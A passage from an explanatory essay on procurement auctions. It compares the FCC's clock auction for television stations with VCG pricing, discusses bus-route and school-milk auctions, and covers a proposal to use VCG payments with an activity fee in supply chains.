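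In exchange, the FCC gave up any guarantee of buying the right stations. Milgrom and Segal prove that a clock auction can always find the exact optimum only if the auctioneer treats the stations as substitutes. In the example they are complements, because buying station 1 is useful only if the FCC also buys station 3. Relative prices therefore matter a great deal. The FCC set each station's price in proportion to the square root of the product of the population it reached and the number of stations it interfered with.

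Milgrom and Segal report five simulations of a smaller problem, with 202 stations in and around New York City. The stations that the clock auction bought were worth 5% more on average than the cheapest workable set, and 10% more in the worst run. The clock auction paid 24% less than VCG on average. Each simulated clock auction took about 1.5 hours of processor time, compared with more than 90 days for VCG. For the whole country, sufficiently accurate VCG prices could not be computed even with weeks of processor time.

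These simulations assume that every station has a separate owner who bids honestly. But some investors had bought several stations in the same area, and an owner of two stations can profit by withholding one to raise the price of the other. The law keeps the bids secret, which makes it hard to measure how often this happened. In later simulations that inferred values from the actual bids, Milgrom and his colleagues again found high efficiency and much lower payments than under VCG.

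Rothkopf doubted the practical value of research on mechanisms that keep honest bidding a dominant strategy by compromising on other goals. The FCC's $10.1 billion purchase is a strong counterexample, at least where most bidders have one thing to sell and little money for advisers. The FCC used a related clock design again in 2018 to buy commitments to provide broadband in underserved areas of the country.

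### Bus routes and school milk

Computational difficulty ruled out VCG for the television stations, but it can't explain why organisers avoid VCG in smaller auctions. Ausubel and Milgrom point to auctions for London bus routes and Chilean school milk programmes, where organisers let suppliers bid on packages despite the added burden but did not use VCG prices. Ausubel and Milgrom conclude that complexity "cannot be the whole explanation" of VCG's rarity.

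VCG would have required one more optimisation for each winner, which is little extra work once the organiser can solve the first problem. It would have given suppliers a reason to bid honestly on more packages, but that advantage is smaller when each bid takes a lot of work to prepare. So complexity may have reduced the benefits of VCG in these auctions, though it didn't make VCG impossible.

Ausubel and Milgrom put more weight on low revenue, which for a buyer means high cost. In the first television example, VCG pays 75 when station 2 would have sold for 60. A city buying bus services could face the same problem if two small operators together displaced a large one. It isn't clear from the two cases whether this put the organisers off, but the cases weaken the argument that VCG would spread if computers were faster.

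### A proposal for supply chains

In a 2026 paper, Bergemann and colleagues propose extending a retailer's internal planning system to its suppliers by adding VCG payments. A coordinator proposes a delivery plan and prices, each participant's software agent replies with the plan it would prefer, and the coordinator adjusts the proposal until the agents agree. If benefits and costs are well behaved, this process finds the best joint plan without anyone having to list a value for every possible plan.

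The VCG payments compare the plan with the existing arrangement, in which the retailer orders goods as it needs them. Suppose a new plan would save a supplier 30 and cost the retailer 10. The supplier pays the retailer 10 and gains 20. The retailer only breaks even, so it has no financial reason to run the system.

Bergemann and colleagues therefore add a fixed activity fee. With a fee of 8, the supplier would pay 18 and both sides would gain. But the retailer doesn't know the supplier's savings in advance, and a fee above 20 would make the supplier refuse a worthwhile plan. They suggest testing different fees over time. They also note a credibility problem, because the retailer would run the mechanism while taking part in it.
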